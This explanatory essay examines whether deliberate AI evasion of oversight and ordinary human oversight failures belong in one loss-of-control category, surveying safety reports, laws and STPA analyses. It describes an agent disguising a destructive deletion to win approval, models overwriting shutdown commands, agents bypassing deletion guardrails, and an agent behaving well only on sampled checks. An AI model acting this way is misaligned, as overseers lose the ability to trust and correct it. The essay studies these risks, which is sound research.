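# Should deliberate evasion by AI systems and ordinary oversight failures be one risk category?

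## The two kinds of failure and what merging them means

In writing about AI risk, loss of control means a situation in which AI systems operate outside human control. Official definitions differ on what must cause it, how severe it must be and whether people could still regain control. It can happen in two different ways. An AI system may work against the people who supervise it, for instance by hiding what it does. Or the supervision may fail without the system undermining it, because the supervisors have too much to check, trust the system too much or follow a bad procedure. Some authors call these active and passive loss of control. Many reports, laws and risk taxonomies put both in one category, and whether they should depends on how people use that category.

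### One incident, two causes

In a hypothetical incident, a payments company maintains its databases with an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out multi-step tasks. The agent must keep a nightly job within a storage limit. One night it deletes four months of audit records, the logs that show which employee or program changed which account. Company rules require a human reviewer to approve every such deletion, and a reviewer approves this one.

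In the first version of the story, the agent submits the deletion under the description "clear temporary cache files". The command that removes the audit records is in a script that the approval screen does not display. The reviewer reads the description, finds it reasonable and approves the request.

In the second version, the description reads "delete audit records, January to April", with the command shown beneath it. The reviewer has about 400 approvals to get through that shift and clicks "approve" without reading.

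In both versions the same records are gone and the same reviewer's name is on the approval, so nobody could tell from the damage which one had happened. In the disguised deletion, the reviewer did the job but got false information, while in the plain-view deletion, the reviewer had correct information but never used it.

### Deliberate evasion

The disguised deletion is a case of deliberate evasion, meaning behaviour by an AI system that works against human control in pursuit of a goal. Nobody has settled whether a language model can intend anything, so "deliberate" is defined here based only on what the system does, particularly how its behaviour changes when circumstances change.

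*Discovering Agents* (2022) defines agents as systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects on the world. A rock blocking a stream is not an agent, because it would lie in the same place even if it didn't block the stream's flow. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) extends this idea to intention, inferring what a behaviour was for by changing something in the environment and observing whether the behaviour changes with it. The paper proves that, for an ideal system, intention inferred from behaviour matches intention defined by the system's own model of the world. An ideal system here is one that picks the best available policy under every such change and switches policy only for a strict gain. Real systems fall short of that ideal, and the paper acknowledges that its behavioural definition may attribute intent to a very broad range of systems.

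An investigator could apply the idea to the audit records by rerunning the task with one thing changed at a time. They could remove the approval requirement and check whether the agent still describes the deletion as a cache clean-up, or show reviewers the full script and check whether the agent moves the command somewhere else. If the false description appears when a truthful one would lead to a refusal, and disappears when the agent doesn't need the reviewer's approval, then it serves to get past the reviewer. If the agent mislabels the deletion just as often in every condition, it has probably made a plain labelling error. The investigator doesn't need a view about consciousness to run these tests. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) describes this sort of agency as functional rather than phenomenal, where "phenomenal" refers to felt experience.

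Researchers have treated deception in much the same way. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) starts from a philosophical definition under which S deceives T about a proposition if S intentionally causes T's decision or action, T believes the proposition, the proposition is false, and S does not believe it. For algorithms, the paper replaces belief with "acting as though". In the disguised deletion, the reviewer acts as though the files were cache, but the agent does not, because its script picks out the audit records and deletes them.

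Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, give three observable marks that separate a strategy from an error. The misleading signal becomes more likely as it becomes more useful to the system, it recurs in similar situations, and controlled interventions show that it shifts the other party's beliefs and actions to the system's benefit. One deletion with one false label can't meet this standard without reruns, because a single incident can't show recurrence.

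Observers often skip that work. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critique from the UK AI Security Institute, discusses a study of models cheating at chess that counted an unexpected move as a "hack", on the theory that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, though it might also have been playing badly. The paper raises a different problem with a well-known study of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests). The researchers had told or trained the models to underperform, so the result fits ordinary instruction-following. Before speaking of evasion, then, the investigator of the audit records has to rule out both that the agent made a mistake and that somebody's instructions told it to describe every deletion as a clean-up.

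Evasion differs from both misalignment and scheming. Misalignment is a system's tendency to act against the intentions of its developers or users. Scheming is the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) counts behaviour as scheming only when it is both covert and misaligned. Evasion is wider than scheming because it can happen in the open. Summerfield and colleagues mention tests in which models overwrote a shutdown command partway through a set of maths problems, sometimes against explicit instructions. Doing so works against human control whether or not the model hides it. The invented incident resembles real ones: Shaffer Shane and colleagues report that coding agents got round guardrails against deleting files, and important files were lost.

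### Oversight lapse

An oversight lapse is a failure of the people or procedures meant to supervise an AI system that the system did not try to cause. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, describes oversight as having at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and is able to intervene if necessary. Any of these can fail, and the document collects cases from public administration in which they did.

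Understaffing is the plainest form of ordinary oversight failure. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could override it, but they had excessive workloads, little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

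Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Experiments have found it even in experienced radiologists. Police in Durham, England, began using a reoffending score in 2017 when deciding between custody and rehabilitation. Officers made the final decision, but they frequently followed the score.

Alert fatigue occurs when people see so many warnings or requests that they stop paying attention to each one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a version called "approval fatigue", in which an AI agent keeps asking for permission and its user keeps granting it. Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, a coding agent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those prompts are presumably harmless, so the company also had 1,053 paid testers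 work through a coding session in which one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was arguing for its own automated replacement for these prompts, and the testers may have been careless because they were not protecting their own code. Still, no agent disguised the dangerous command, and testers could read it in the prompt.

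Unclear responsibility leaves people unsure whether they may intervene, or unable to intervene. When England's exam regulator used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied it. When logs are missing, nobody can later establish who saw what. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) calls for audit trails and a record of every override, along with a maximum workload per shift, written roles, and rotation between tasks to prevent habituation. These measures correspond fairly well to the ways oversight lapses.

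Under the checklist, organisations should also look for root causes after a failure and avoid scapegoating. In the plain-view deletion, the 400 approvals are closer to the root cause than the fact that the reviewer clicked through. Robodebt, the Australian scheme that sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019, is a large-scale example. Staff could in theory override the notices, but management set targets for the volume of notices, and many employees processed them without proper review.

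Some behaviour is hard to classify under this definition. Chatbots validate their users more often than human judges do. Mitchell and colleagues list this sycophancy among the influences that wear down an overseer's judgement, while Chen and colleagues classify it as a form of deception. If a flattered reviewer approves a bad change, the label depends on whether the flattery varies with what it achieves, and the investigator must again rerun the task to find out.

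### What a category is for

A risk taxonomy sorts the ways something can go wrong into categories. A safety team can use it to find dangers that nobody has covered, a regulator to decide who is responsible for what, and an engineer to choose safeguards. For example, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's plan for artificial general intelligence, divides the risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, then sets out separate technical strategies for the first two. Readers can see that mistakes and structural risks still need a plan from elsewhere.

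Taxonomies also let researchers count and compare the reported harms and near misses collected in AI incident databases. The counts mean little unless independent coders give the same case the same label, which researchers call inter-rater agreement. A common measure of it for two coders, corrected for chance, is Cohen's kappa: κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the share of cases on which the coders agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. The correction can be large. If two coders each assign labels at random, 90% "oversight lapse" and 10% "deliberate evasion", they will agree on about 82% of cases (0.9² + 0.1²) but have a kappa of about zero.

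A taxonomy can sort events by cause or by outcome. The two versions of the audit-record story are one event, a loss of records, when sorted by outcome, but two when sorted by cause. Both schemes are valid, and which one to use depends on the purpose. An insurer has to distinguish arson from faulty wiring, but a fire brigade can treat them alike while the house is burning.

Lumping means grouping cases by what they share, and splitting means separating them by how they differ. The naturalist Edward Newman paired "hair-splitting" with "lumping" in a botanical journal in 1845, the earliest joint use Glenn Branch could find for NCSE's *Whence Lumpers and Splitters?*. Charles Darwin usually gets the credit, for writing to J. D. Hooker on 1 August 1857 that "It is good to have hair-splitters & lumpers".

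*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines an argument that a model could not scheme successfully. In one sentence, it lists automation bias, alert fatigue, time pressure and manipulation by model outputs together as ways human oversight can fail. The grouping is sensible for deciding how far to rely on human oversight, since all four are reasons to rely on it less. A reader asking whether the model had done anything wrong would want manipulation listed separately.

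Merging the two categories is also harder to undo than separating them. Separate counts of evasions and lapses are easy to add up later, but splitting a combined total means reopening every case, and the logs may no longer exist.

At worst, merging categories produces a catch-all whose members share only that they fit nowhere else. Biologists used to put every organism with complex cells that was not an animal, a plant or a fungus in a kingdom called Protista, so knowing that an organism belonged there told them little beyond what it was not. A merged category of evasions and oversight failures can avoid this problem because its members can share a specific feature, a human check that should have stopped the system and didn't. The category would start to become a catch-all if people used it for any AI incident that nobody could explain.

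Merging the two categories does harm only if it hides a difference that would change a decision, so the dispute is not really about which grouping is more natural. The payments company will restore its records from backup whatever the cause, but the cause matters when it decides whether to keep the agent running on its other databases. If the agent disguised the deletion, every description it has submitted is suspect, including the ones reviewers approved last month. If the reviewer clicked through an accurate description, the company should look at the review queue first. A manager who reads only "loss of control, audit records deleted" in an incident report can't tell which happened. A line for the cause under the same heading would solve this, so a shared heading by itself may do no harm.

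Chen and colleagues' distinction between deception and hallucination, which is fabricating content without any strategy behind it, passes this test. Both give users false statements, but Chen and colleagues recommend different remedies. For hallucination they recommend better data and calibration, and for deception they recommend adversarial testing, causal analysis and governance measures. A developer who confused the two could spend money on the wrong remedy.

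People who classify AI failures can treat deliberate evasion and oversight lapses in three ways. Lumpers want one category, because people have lost control either way and much of the response is the same. Splitters want two, because a system that works against its supervisors and an overworked supervisor need different remedies. Others would replace the single label with attribute coding, which records several independent features of each incident, such as who acted, with what intent and which check failed.

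## Where current reports, laws and taxonomies merge or separate the two

Few authors say which of these approaches they take, so readers have to infer it from their definitions. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared published definitions of loss of control and found no consensus. They highlight differences in how capable a system has to be, whether people lose control or only oversight, and whether they can get it back. Definitions also differ on whether the system has to cause the loss, which determines whether an oversight lapse counts as loss of control.

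The plain-view deletion is too small to be a good test case. Many definitions reserve "loss of control" for situations that people cannot easily reverse, and the payments company restores its records from backup, so neither version of the incident would qualify. For a fairer test, suppose the company hands all its database work to agents and its reviewers approve everything unread for years, until nobody on the staff can run the databases without the agents. No agent has hidden anything or resisted anyone. These years of unread approvals would count as a loss of control under some texts' definitions but not under others, and several texts leave the question open.

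### The International AI Safety Reports and the Singapore Consensus

The boundary between deliberate evasion and ordinary oversight failures has moved back and forth in a series of reports that share many contributors. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) is a review of the evidence that governments initiated at a 2023 summit. It describes two kinds of loss-of-control scenario, in both of which nobody controls the AI systems and there is "no clear path to regaining control". In active loss of control, a system behaves in ways that undermine human control, for instance by obscuring what it is doing or making itself difficult to shut down. Loss of control is passive when people delegate important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or stop overseeing systems because they trust them and nobody requires them to check. The report bases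 the passive kind partly on research into automation bias, and adds that competition can push companies and governments to delegate more than they would otherwise choose.

The years of unread approvals fit this description of passive loss well, but they fit less well with the report's definition of control, which is the ability to oversee a system and to adjust or halt it. Reviewers who stop reading still have that ability, at least at first. The two passages are consistent only if passive loss begins later, once people could no longer take the work back. On that reading, neither a single careless approval nor a month of them counts as passive loss.

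The first edition distinguishes active from passive scenarios, but the rest of its section covers only active ones, on the ground that they are more commonly discussed. A later passage acknowledges that passive scenarios have received "particularly limited study". Limited research is a weak reason for leaving out a risk, since a neglected risk will stay neglected if every review skips it for that reason.

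In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) made the narrowing formal. They changed the end of the definition so that regaining control must now be "either extremely costly or impossible", and a footnote restricts the section to active scenarios. According to the footnote, the section on risks to human autonomy partly discusses scenarios similar to the passive ones. The two sections are in different parts of the report because it classes loss of control as a malfunction and the erosion of human autonomy as a systemic risk.

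The footnote gives no reason for the split. In the foreword, Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, says the team narrowed the whole edition to risks emerging at the frontier of AI capabilities. The narrower scope may partly explain the split, but the report still covers automation bias in a different place.

The move changes how the report covers oversight lapses. The autonomy section treats automation bias mainly as an effect on a person's own judgement, alongside dependence on AI companions and effects on mental health. It cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants checked an AI system's suggestions in an annotation task. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort or when they already thought well of AI. The finding applies directly to overworked reviewers, but the loss-of-control section doesn't include it. The autonomy section also says weaker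 decision-making skills could impair people's ability to oversee AI in critical sectors, though it calls such wider effects highly speculative.

The second edition's loss-of-control section gives human failings a secondary role. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for the scenarios they cover: the system has the necessary capabilities, it has a propensity to use them harmfully, and people deploy it where it has the access and opportunity to do damage. Competition, they add, may press deployers to spend less on safeguards. They therefore treat poor oversight as something a harmful system could exploit, rather than as a form of loss of control in itself. A company that can no longer function without its well-behaved agents does not fit fully into either of the two sections.

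The restriction is also easy to lose, because it is in a footnote and the definition itself does not mention cause. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on how to respond when control fails, quotes the definition and adopts it for a different purpose, which is to select risks by severity. The definition limits the paper's subject to catastrophic and existential risks, which the paper treats as meriting a different kind of urgency. The paper builds its own taxonomy on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible". Someone who takes the definition from the second edition without its footnote gets a category that would include the unread approvals if their consequences were bad enough.

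Five months after the second edition, another group drew the line differently. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in the July 2026 edition of the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, kept the older phrase about "no clear path to regaining control" and stated that it covers both "passively ceding control" and systems that actively undermine control measures in pursuit of their own goals. They add that people could deliberately release highly autonomous systems, or that AI systems could gradually accumulate economic, cultural and governmental influence until human control over institutions is no longer meaningful. The unread approvals clearly count under this definition.

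The safety report and the Singapore Consensus draw the boundary differently, but the people behind them overlap. Bengio chairs the safety report and sits on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus, and several writers worked on both. The Singapore Consensus describes itself as a complement to the safety report, and neither group argues against the other's boundary. The difference may simply come from the documents' purposes. A research agenda can easily include a neglected problem, but a review needs evidence to discuss under each heading, and there is less evidence on passive loss.

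Although the Singapore group's definition merges the two, its advice to researchers on assessing the risk concentrates on capabilities and propensities for undermining control, such as evading oversight, resisting shutdown and replicating without permission. For gradual, passive loss of control, the group recommends trying to understand the dynamics and having informed conversations about them. It proposes no measurement of passive loss comparable to a shutdown-resistance test.

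In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) give the fullest reason for leaving out passive loss of control. They define loss of control broadly, as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer a system, but review only systems that seek power and resist oversight without any human intending it. They consider this the most severe and least reversible scenario, because a system that resists correction is "qualitatively harder to recover from" than one that is merely unpredictable.

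That is a good reason to treat evasion separately from malfunction. It is a less convincing reason to set aside passive loss, because the comparison is with an unpredictable system, not with an organisation that has forgotten how to manage without one. Nothing would resist the payments company if it tried to take back its databases, but it would still have to find and train people to run them, perhaps while the databases were failing.

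In their review, Uuk and colleagues rated 19 empirical studies covering eight properties, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication, and concluded that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible". They mean that supporting evidence exists but has serious limitations, and they don't estimate a probability. They list the omission of passive and delegated routes as a limitation. Their verdict therefore applies to evasion and not to loss of control through human lapses, although a headline calling loss of control "weakly plausible" would suggest that it covers both.

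### Laws and codes

The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which guides model developers on complying with the AI Act, requires them to assess and reduce four systemic risks, including loss of control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), a paper that applies safety engineering to the problem, quotes the Code's full definition, which begins with the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This part of the definition doesn't specify a cause, so it could cover both deliberate evasion and ordinary oversight failures.

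The next sentence lists eight things from which such risks "may emerge", including misalignment, deception, self-replication, resistance to goal modification and power-seeking. All eight concern a model's traits or behaviour. The list omits overwork, excess trust and bad procedure, which can lead to ordinary oversight failures. The word "may" suggests that the list is not exhaustive, so such failures are not ruled out, but nothing in the list would prompt a developer to consider them.

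The word "ability" also matters. A reviewer who clicks "approve" without reading still has the ability they failed to use. Over years of unread approvals, though, the company loses that ability through its own neglect. Some evidence suggests that unused skills fade in this way. In the second safety report, Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of working with it. Detecting tumours is very different from shutting down a model, but a supervisor who no longer does the underlying work may similarly become worse at noticing when the system does it badly. A lapse would therefore count under the Code's first sentence once it had gone on long enough for the people responsible to lose the ability.

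The Code's emphasis on models makes sense because it addresses developers, who can retrain a model or restrict what it does but can't hire more reviewers for every customer. Stix and colleagues point out that its wording does not imply that the loss is irreversible, so the Code also sets a lower bar for severity than the safety reports do.

In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. The bill would have the Department of Energy evaluate the likelihood of loss-of-control scenarios, among other incidents. Its definition, which Stix and colleagues quote in full, consists of seven alternatives. An AI system could:

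- behave contrary to its instructions or programming;
- deviate from rules that its designers or operators set;
- alter operational rules or safety constraints without authorisation;
- operate beyond its intended scope;
- pursue goals different from the intended ones;
- subvert oversight or shutdown mechanisms;
- "otherwise" behave unpredictably so as to be harmful to humanity.

Only the sixth is plainly evasion, although altering safety constraints or pursuing different goals could involve it. The others would also cover a confused agent that misreads an instruction. The bill therefore merges evasion with malfunction. All seven alternatives require the AI system to do something wrong, and a supervisor's failure alone is not enough. If the payments company's agents followed their instructions throughout, the unread approvals would not count, however dependent the company became. If an agent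 strayed outside its intended scope and a reviewer approved the action, the incident would count because of what the agent did, whether or not the reviewer was paying attention.

Asking whether there is one category or two can be ambiguous, because a regulator may reject a separate category for evasion and still leave out ordinary oversight failures entirely.

California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, comes closest to a legal separation. The act requires developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. A committee analysis from the California State Assembly lists four kinds:

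- unauthorised access to, or modification or removal of, a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour.

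Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary of the act, quotes a further condition on the last kind, which is that the deception must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Deceptive evasion thus has its own entry, with its own trigger. A developer that catches its model falsifying the monitoring logs may have to report this before anyone is hurt, if the behaviour shows that catastrophic risk has increased. Loss of control has a separate entry and becomes reportable under it only after a death or an injury. That entry doesn't specify a cause, so it could cover an oversight lapse, but a developer whose staff had merely stopped reading the logs would have nothing to report under it until somebody was harmed. The state would therefore not learn of near misses caused by inattentive staff.

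The act's definition of catastrophic risk makes a similar division. It covers foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident and by one of several routes. One route is "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", in the text of the act reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* describes another, in which a model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The conduct must also be a cyberattack, or must amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. Reviewers who approve everything unread arguably provide no meaningful oversight, so a lapse could satisfy the supervision condition, but it would not be sufficient without such conduct by the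 model.

### Definitions built on failed oversight

Other authors define the risk by what happens to human oversight, so their definitions tend to include lapses. The clearest example is a 2025 report on emergency preparedness from RAND, an American policy research organisation. Stix and colleagues quote its definition as situations in which "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. This definition does not distinguish between oversight that fails because a system deceived the overseers and oversight that fails because the overseers were not looking. It also does not require that control be hard to regain. Even the plain-view deletion might count, if the missing audit records had potentially catastrophic consequences.

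By contrast, the definition in the Gladstone Action Plan, a 2024 document in the same comparison, requires an AI system to become so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". The unread approvals don't meet this definition, because nobody tried to contain the agents. The RAND and Gladstone definitions could both describe the same runaway system, and they differ most in cases where people did not try to contain the system.

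The most explicit merger comes from work on critical infrastructure such as power grids, water and hospitals. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a literature review from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, sorts the security risks of advanced AI into five dimensions. One dimension, "control authority", concerns who or what determines the outcome when a system is compromised or under stress. It has four parts: automation bias, alignment failure, goal misgeneralisation (a system that behaved well in training pursues a different goal in use) and the gap between the speed of machine decisions and the speed of human approval. The mechanisms listed for this dimension include both operators who miss alerts through over-reliance and groups of AI agents that resist human correction.

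The categories under the heading also merge the two. Thapa and colleagues began with ten questions for each dimension, coded their sources against them, and then combined questions that seemed related. Three of the questions on control authority covered who exercises effective control, how far operators can correct or override an AI system during an incident, and how well operators calibrate their trust in it. They combined these three into a single category, "automation bias", because they saw over-trust and inability to override as "two manifestations of collapsed human authority". An agent that blocked an operator's override could therefore be classified under a term that normally refers to the operator's own mistake.

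The review used three criteria for combining questions: a shared analytical focus, repeated overlap in the evidence, and inseparability in the practice of running infrastructure. The last is the most persuasive. A grid controller with seconds to act needs to know whether anyone can still intervene, and the answer is equally bad whether the controller trusts the system too much or the system ignores the controller. Overlap in the evidence is weaker support, because it may only show that authors discuss the two problems together. The review describes its coding as interpretive and warns that dimensions chosen in advance may favour findings that fit them.

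In one of their examples, an attacker tampers with a document that a grid operator's AI assistant relies on, and the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action. The human operator, short of time and worn down by alerts, accepts it because it looks consistent with procedure. Under control authority, the reviewers record that time pressure, automation bias and opaque recommendations degraded human control. Because the attacker was an outsider, they record the tampering under a separate dimension for routes of infiltration, so their scheme as a whole preserves the cause. If the assistant itself had misled the operator in pursuit of a goal, both the deception and the operator's fatigue would have gone under control authority, though the deception could still have been listed separately there as an alignment failure.

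The table marks a text "merged" if both severe evasion and the years of unread approvals would count under it, and "separated" if it excludes lapses or puts them elsewhere.

| Text | Date | Defining feature | Evasion and lapses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *International AI Safety Report*, first edition | January 2025 | Outside anyone's control, with no clear path back | Merged in the definition; detailed analysis covers active loss only |
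| EU Code of Practice | 2025 | People lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model | Unclear; all listed sources concern the model |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | 2025 | The system breaks rules, exceeds its scope, subverts oversight or is harmfully unpredictable | Separated; evasion grouped with malfunction, lapses left out |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | Separate reports for injurious loss of control and for deceptive subversion | Deceptive evasion separated; status of lapses unclear |
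| RAND report | 2025 | Human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI | Merged |
| *International AI Safety Report*, second edition | February 2026 | Regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | Separated by a footnote |
| *Singapore Consensus* | July 2026 | Outside human control, with no clear path back | Merged |
| Uuk and colleagues | October 2026 | Developers cannot reliably predict or steer the system | Separated; passive loss excluded |
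| Thapa and colleagues | 2026 | People lose effective authority over outcomes | Merged |

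## The case for one category

Deliberate evasion and oversight lapses have different causes. The case for a single category is that people can do much of the work of preventing, preparing for and stopping a loss of control without knowing which cause they face. Safety engineers had the most developed version of this argument long before anyone applied it to AI.

### An accident as a failed control loop

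Engineers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power learned that accidents can happen when no single part has broken. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, built a theory of accidents around this observation, the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP). In STAMP, a system is safe as long as it stays within limits called safety constraints, and a controller, which can be a person or a machine, acts to keep it there. An accident happens when this control loop fails, so every accident counts as a loss of control, whether a valve stuck, an operator misread a dial or the process itself resisted. For this reason, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* uses the theory to give people who mean different things by "loss of control" a common way to describe how it happens.

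System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method based on the theory, has four steps for finding possible failures before they happen. Analysts could apply it to the payments company's audit records.

They would start with the losses, meaning the outcomes that the people responsible refuse to accept. In this case, the loss is the loss of the audit records. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions are bad enough, such as deletions running without an effective check. They would then reverse the hazard to get a safety constraint, which is that no deletion may run until somebody has effectively checked it.

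In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what. The reviewer is the controller, and the agent and its databases are the controlled process. The reviewer can approve or refuse a request (the control actions) and learns about the request from the approval screen (the feedback). Every controller also has a control algorithm, the rule for choosing an action, and a process model, its picture of what the process is doing.

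The third step is to list unsafe control actions. A controller can fail to act when action is necessary, take an action that creates a hazard, act at the wrong time, or stop an action too soon or continue it too long. In both versions of the incident, the reviewer gives an approval that creates the hazard.

The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain why a controller would take an unsafe action. In the disguised deletion, the reviewer thinks the files are cache. In the plain-view deletion, the reviewer thinks the request is as harmless as the hundreds before it. Both reviewers act on a wrong picture of the system, so the analysts can record a flawed process model in both cases. A reviewer with 400 approvals to get through might instead know that some are dangerous and approve them anyway to clear the queue. The fault would then lie in the control algorithm, but still within the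 same control loop.

The practical benefit of one category is that analysts can derive safety constraints in the first step, before anyone asks about causes. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to an AI coding agent inside a generic frontier AI company, reconstructed from public documents. One of its eight hazards is that staff integrate the agent's output without effective independent verification. From this hazard alone, the paper derives three requirements. The company must verify output before integrating it. It must detect any output that was integrated without verification and stop it spreading until someone has verified it. If losses have already occurred, it must trace everything the output affected and return those systems to a known safe state. A payments company that met all three requirements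 would be better off after either deletion.

A single category also makes it harder to overlook the organisation's role. Carlucci and colleagues define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI system's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They observe that most existing frameworks concentrate on misaligned models. In AI developers' published safety frameworks and the relevant laws, they found a named role with authority to expand a deployment before a full audit, but none with authority to shrink one. Somebody may hold that authority in practice. If nobody does, the gap is dangerous whether the agent is evasive or merely unwatched, and an analyst looking only for scheming models would probably miss it.

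*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* includes a worked example that lists scenarios of ordinary oversight failure and deliberate evasion in the same table. An intelligence agency uses an AI agent to flag bomb threats in chat messages, and human overseers check samples of its decisions. In one scenario, the overseers have come to depend on the agent so heavily that they leave its errors uncorrected. In another, the agent can predict which decisions they will sample and behaves well only on those. In both scenarios, the overseers don't correct the agent, and a bomb threat goes unnoticed.

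It also reports Leveson's argument that control often decays before an accident, because organisations grow complacent or operators' picture of the process goes out of date. By the time something triggers the accident, several weaknesses are already in place, and they will remain if investigators deal only with the trigger. On this view, the agent's false description and the reviewer's careless click are both triggers, and in either case the company should ask how its review process came to depend on one person reading one screen.

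The main objection is that the paper, by its own account, doesn't attempt to address alignment, the problem of getting a system to pursue the goals people intend. Its tables treat misalignment mostly as a mistake by the human controller. They list, among the ways a controller's process model can be wrong, an AI system that pursues a different goal from the intended one and a system that behaves well in tests because it recognises them. An overseer who discovered either problem would have a correct process model but still have a misaligned system. The paper argues in its defence that analysts already use STPA on organisations of people, who can also be deceptive or malign, but it concedes that deception by AI may differ in speed and scale.

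Its detailed analysis also covers only the normal operation of one simple control structure, in which a human controller supervises a process that contains an AI system. It leaves out AI systems that assist the controller, interactions with other AI systems, and the layers of management above the controller. The payments company's reviewer fits this structure. If the company put a second AI model in front of the reviewer to screen requests, that arrangement would need a different control structure.

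STPA is also difficult to cite in favour of a single category because its last step separates the causes again. Carlucci and colleagues trace one unsafe control action, an engineer's failure to correct an agent that isn't doing its task as specified, to several scenarios, including automation bias and actively misleading feedback. They class automation bias with cases in which the controller has correct feedback and still acts wrongly, and misleading feedback with cases in which the feedback is itself wrong, late or missing. An analyst who followed the method to the end would therefore give the two deletions different explanations, so STPA supports merging the hazards and constraints but not the explanations.

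However, its classes don't quite separate evasion from lapses. The class for bad feedback also includes signals buried under a high volume of routine data, which is an ordinary overload problem. A false description belongs in that class whether the agent wrote it to get past the reviewer or mislabelled the files by mistake. The analyst has to find where the loop broke, but not whether anything tried to break it. The classes are also tentative. A language model generated about 250 scenarios, which the team checked, and a separate instance of the model grouped them into broader types.

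The same team also used a method that can't accommodate both causes. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is for finding accidents that build up from ordinary variation in people's and machines' work, with no part failing. In one pattern the team found, a reviewer reads the agent's explanation before or alongside its code, then tends to confirm the explanation instead of judging the code independently. This can happen even to careful reviewers with plenty of time. But FRAM assumes that everyone involved is doing their best under imperfect conditions, and Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that an agent adapting its behaviour to evade monitoring would violate that assumption. So an analyst has to decide whether evasion is a serious possibility before relying on FRAM, and a merged category doesn't help with that decision.

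### Preparing without knowing the trigger

Someone who plans for a loss of control years in advance can't know what will cause it. Stix and colleagues therefore grade events on two scales that don't depend on the cause: severity, which is how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, which is how hard the harm is to interrupt once it has begun.

A search of 130 publications found 40 scenarios that would count as loss of control under at least one of four published definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough to estimate an economic cost. The researchers grouped these by outcome because most scenarios involved several mechanisms, often one setting off another, and they found it largely impossible to separate the mechanisms consistently. This favors a single category, because if researchers can't reliably separate the causes in a written scenario, they may struggle with real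 incidents too, although a real incident at least leaves logs.

Their taxonomy has three degrees:

- Deviation: an event that causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control: an event that causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain.
- Strict loss of control: an event of maximal severity that nobody can reverse, such as human extinction.

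The boundary between Deviation and Bounded is a loss of about $1.4 billion. Stix and colleagues started with a US government threshold of $1 billion for treating a cyberattack on data as a national-level event, and adjusted it for inflation. Eight of the 12 scenarios were Bounded, four were Strict and none was a Deviation, so they conclude that the literature doesn't use "loss of control" for smaller events. Either version of the audit-record deletion would presumably be a Deviation.

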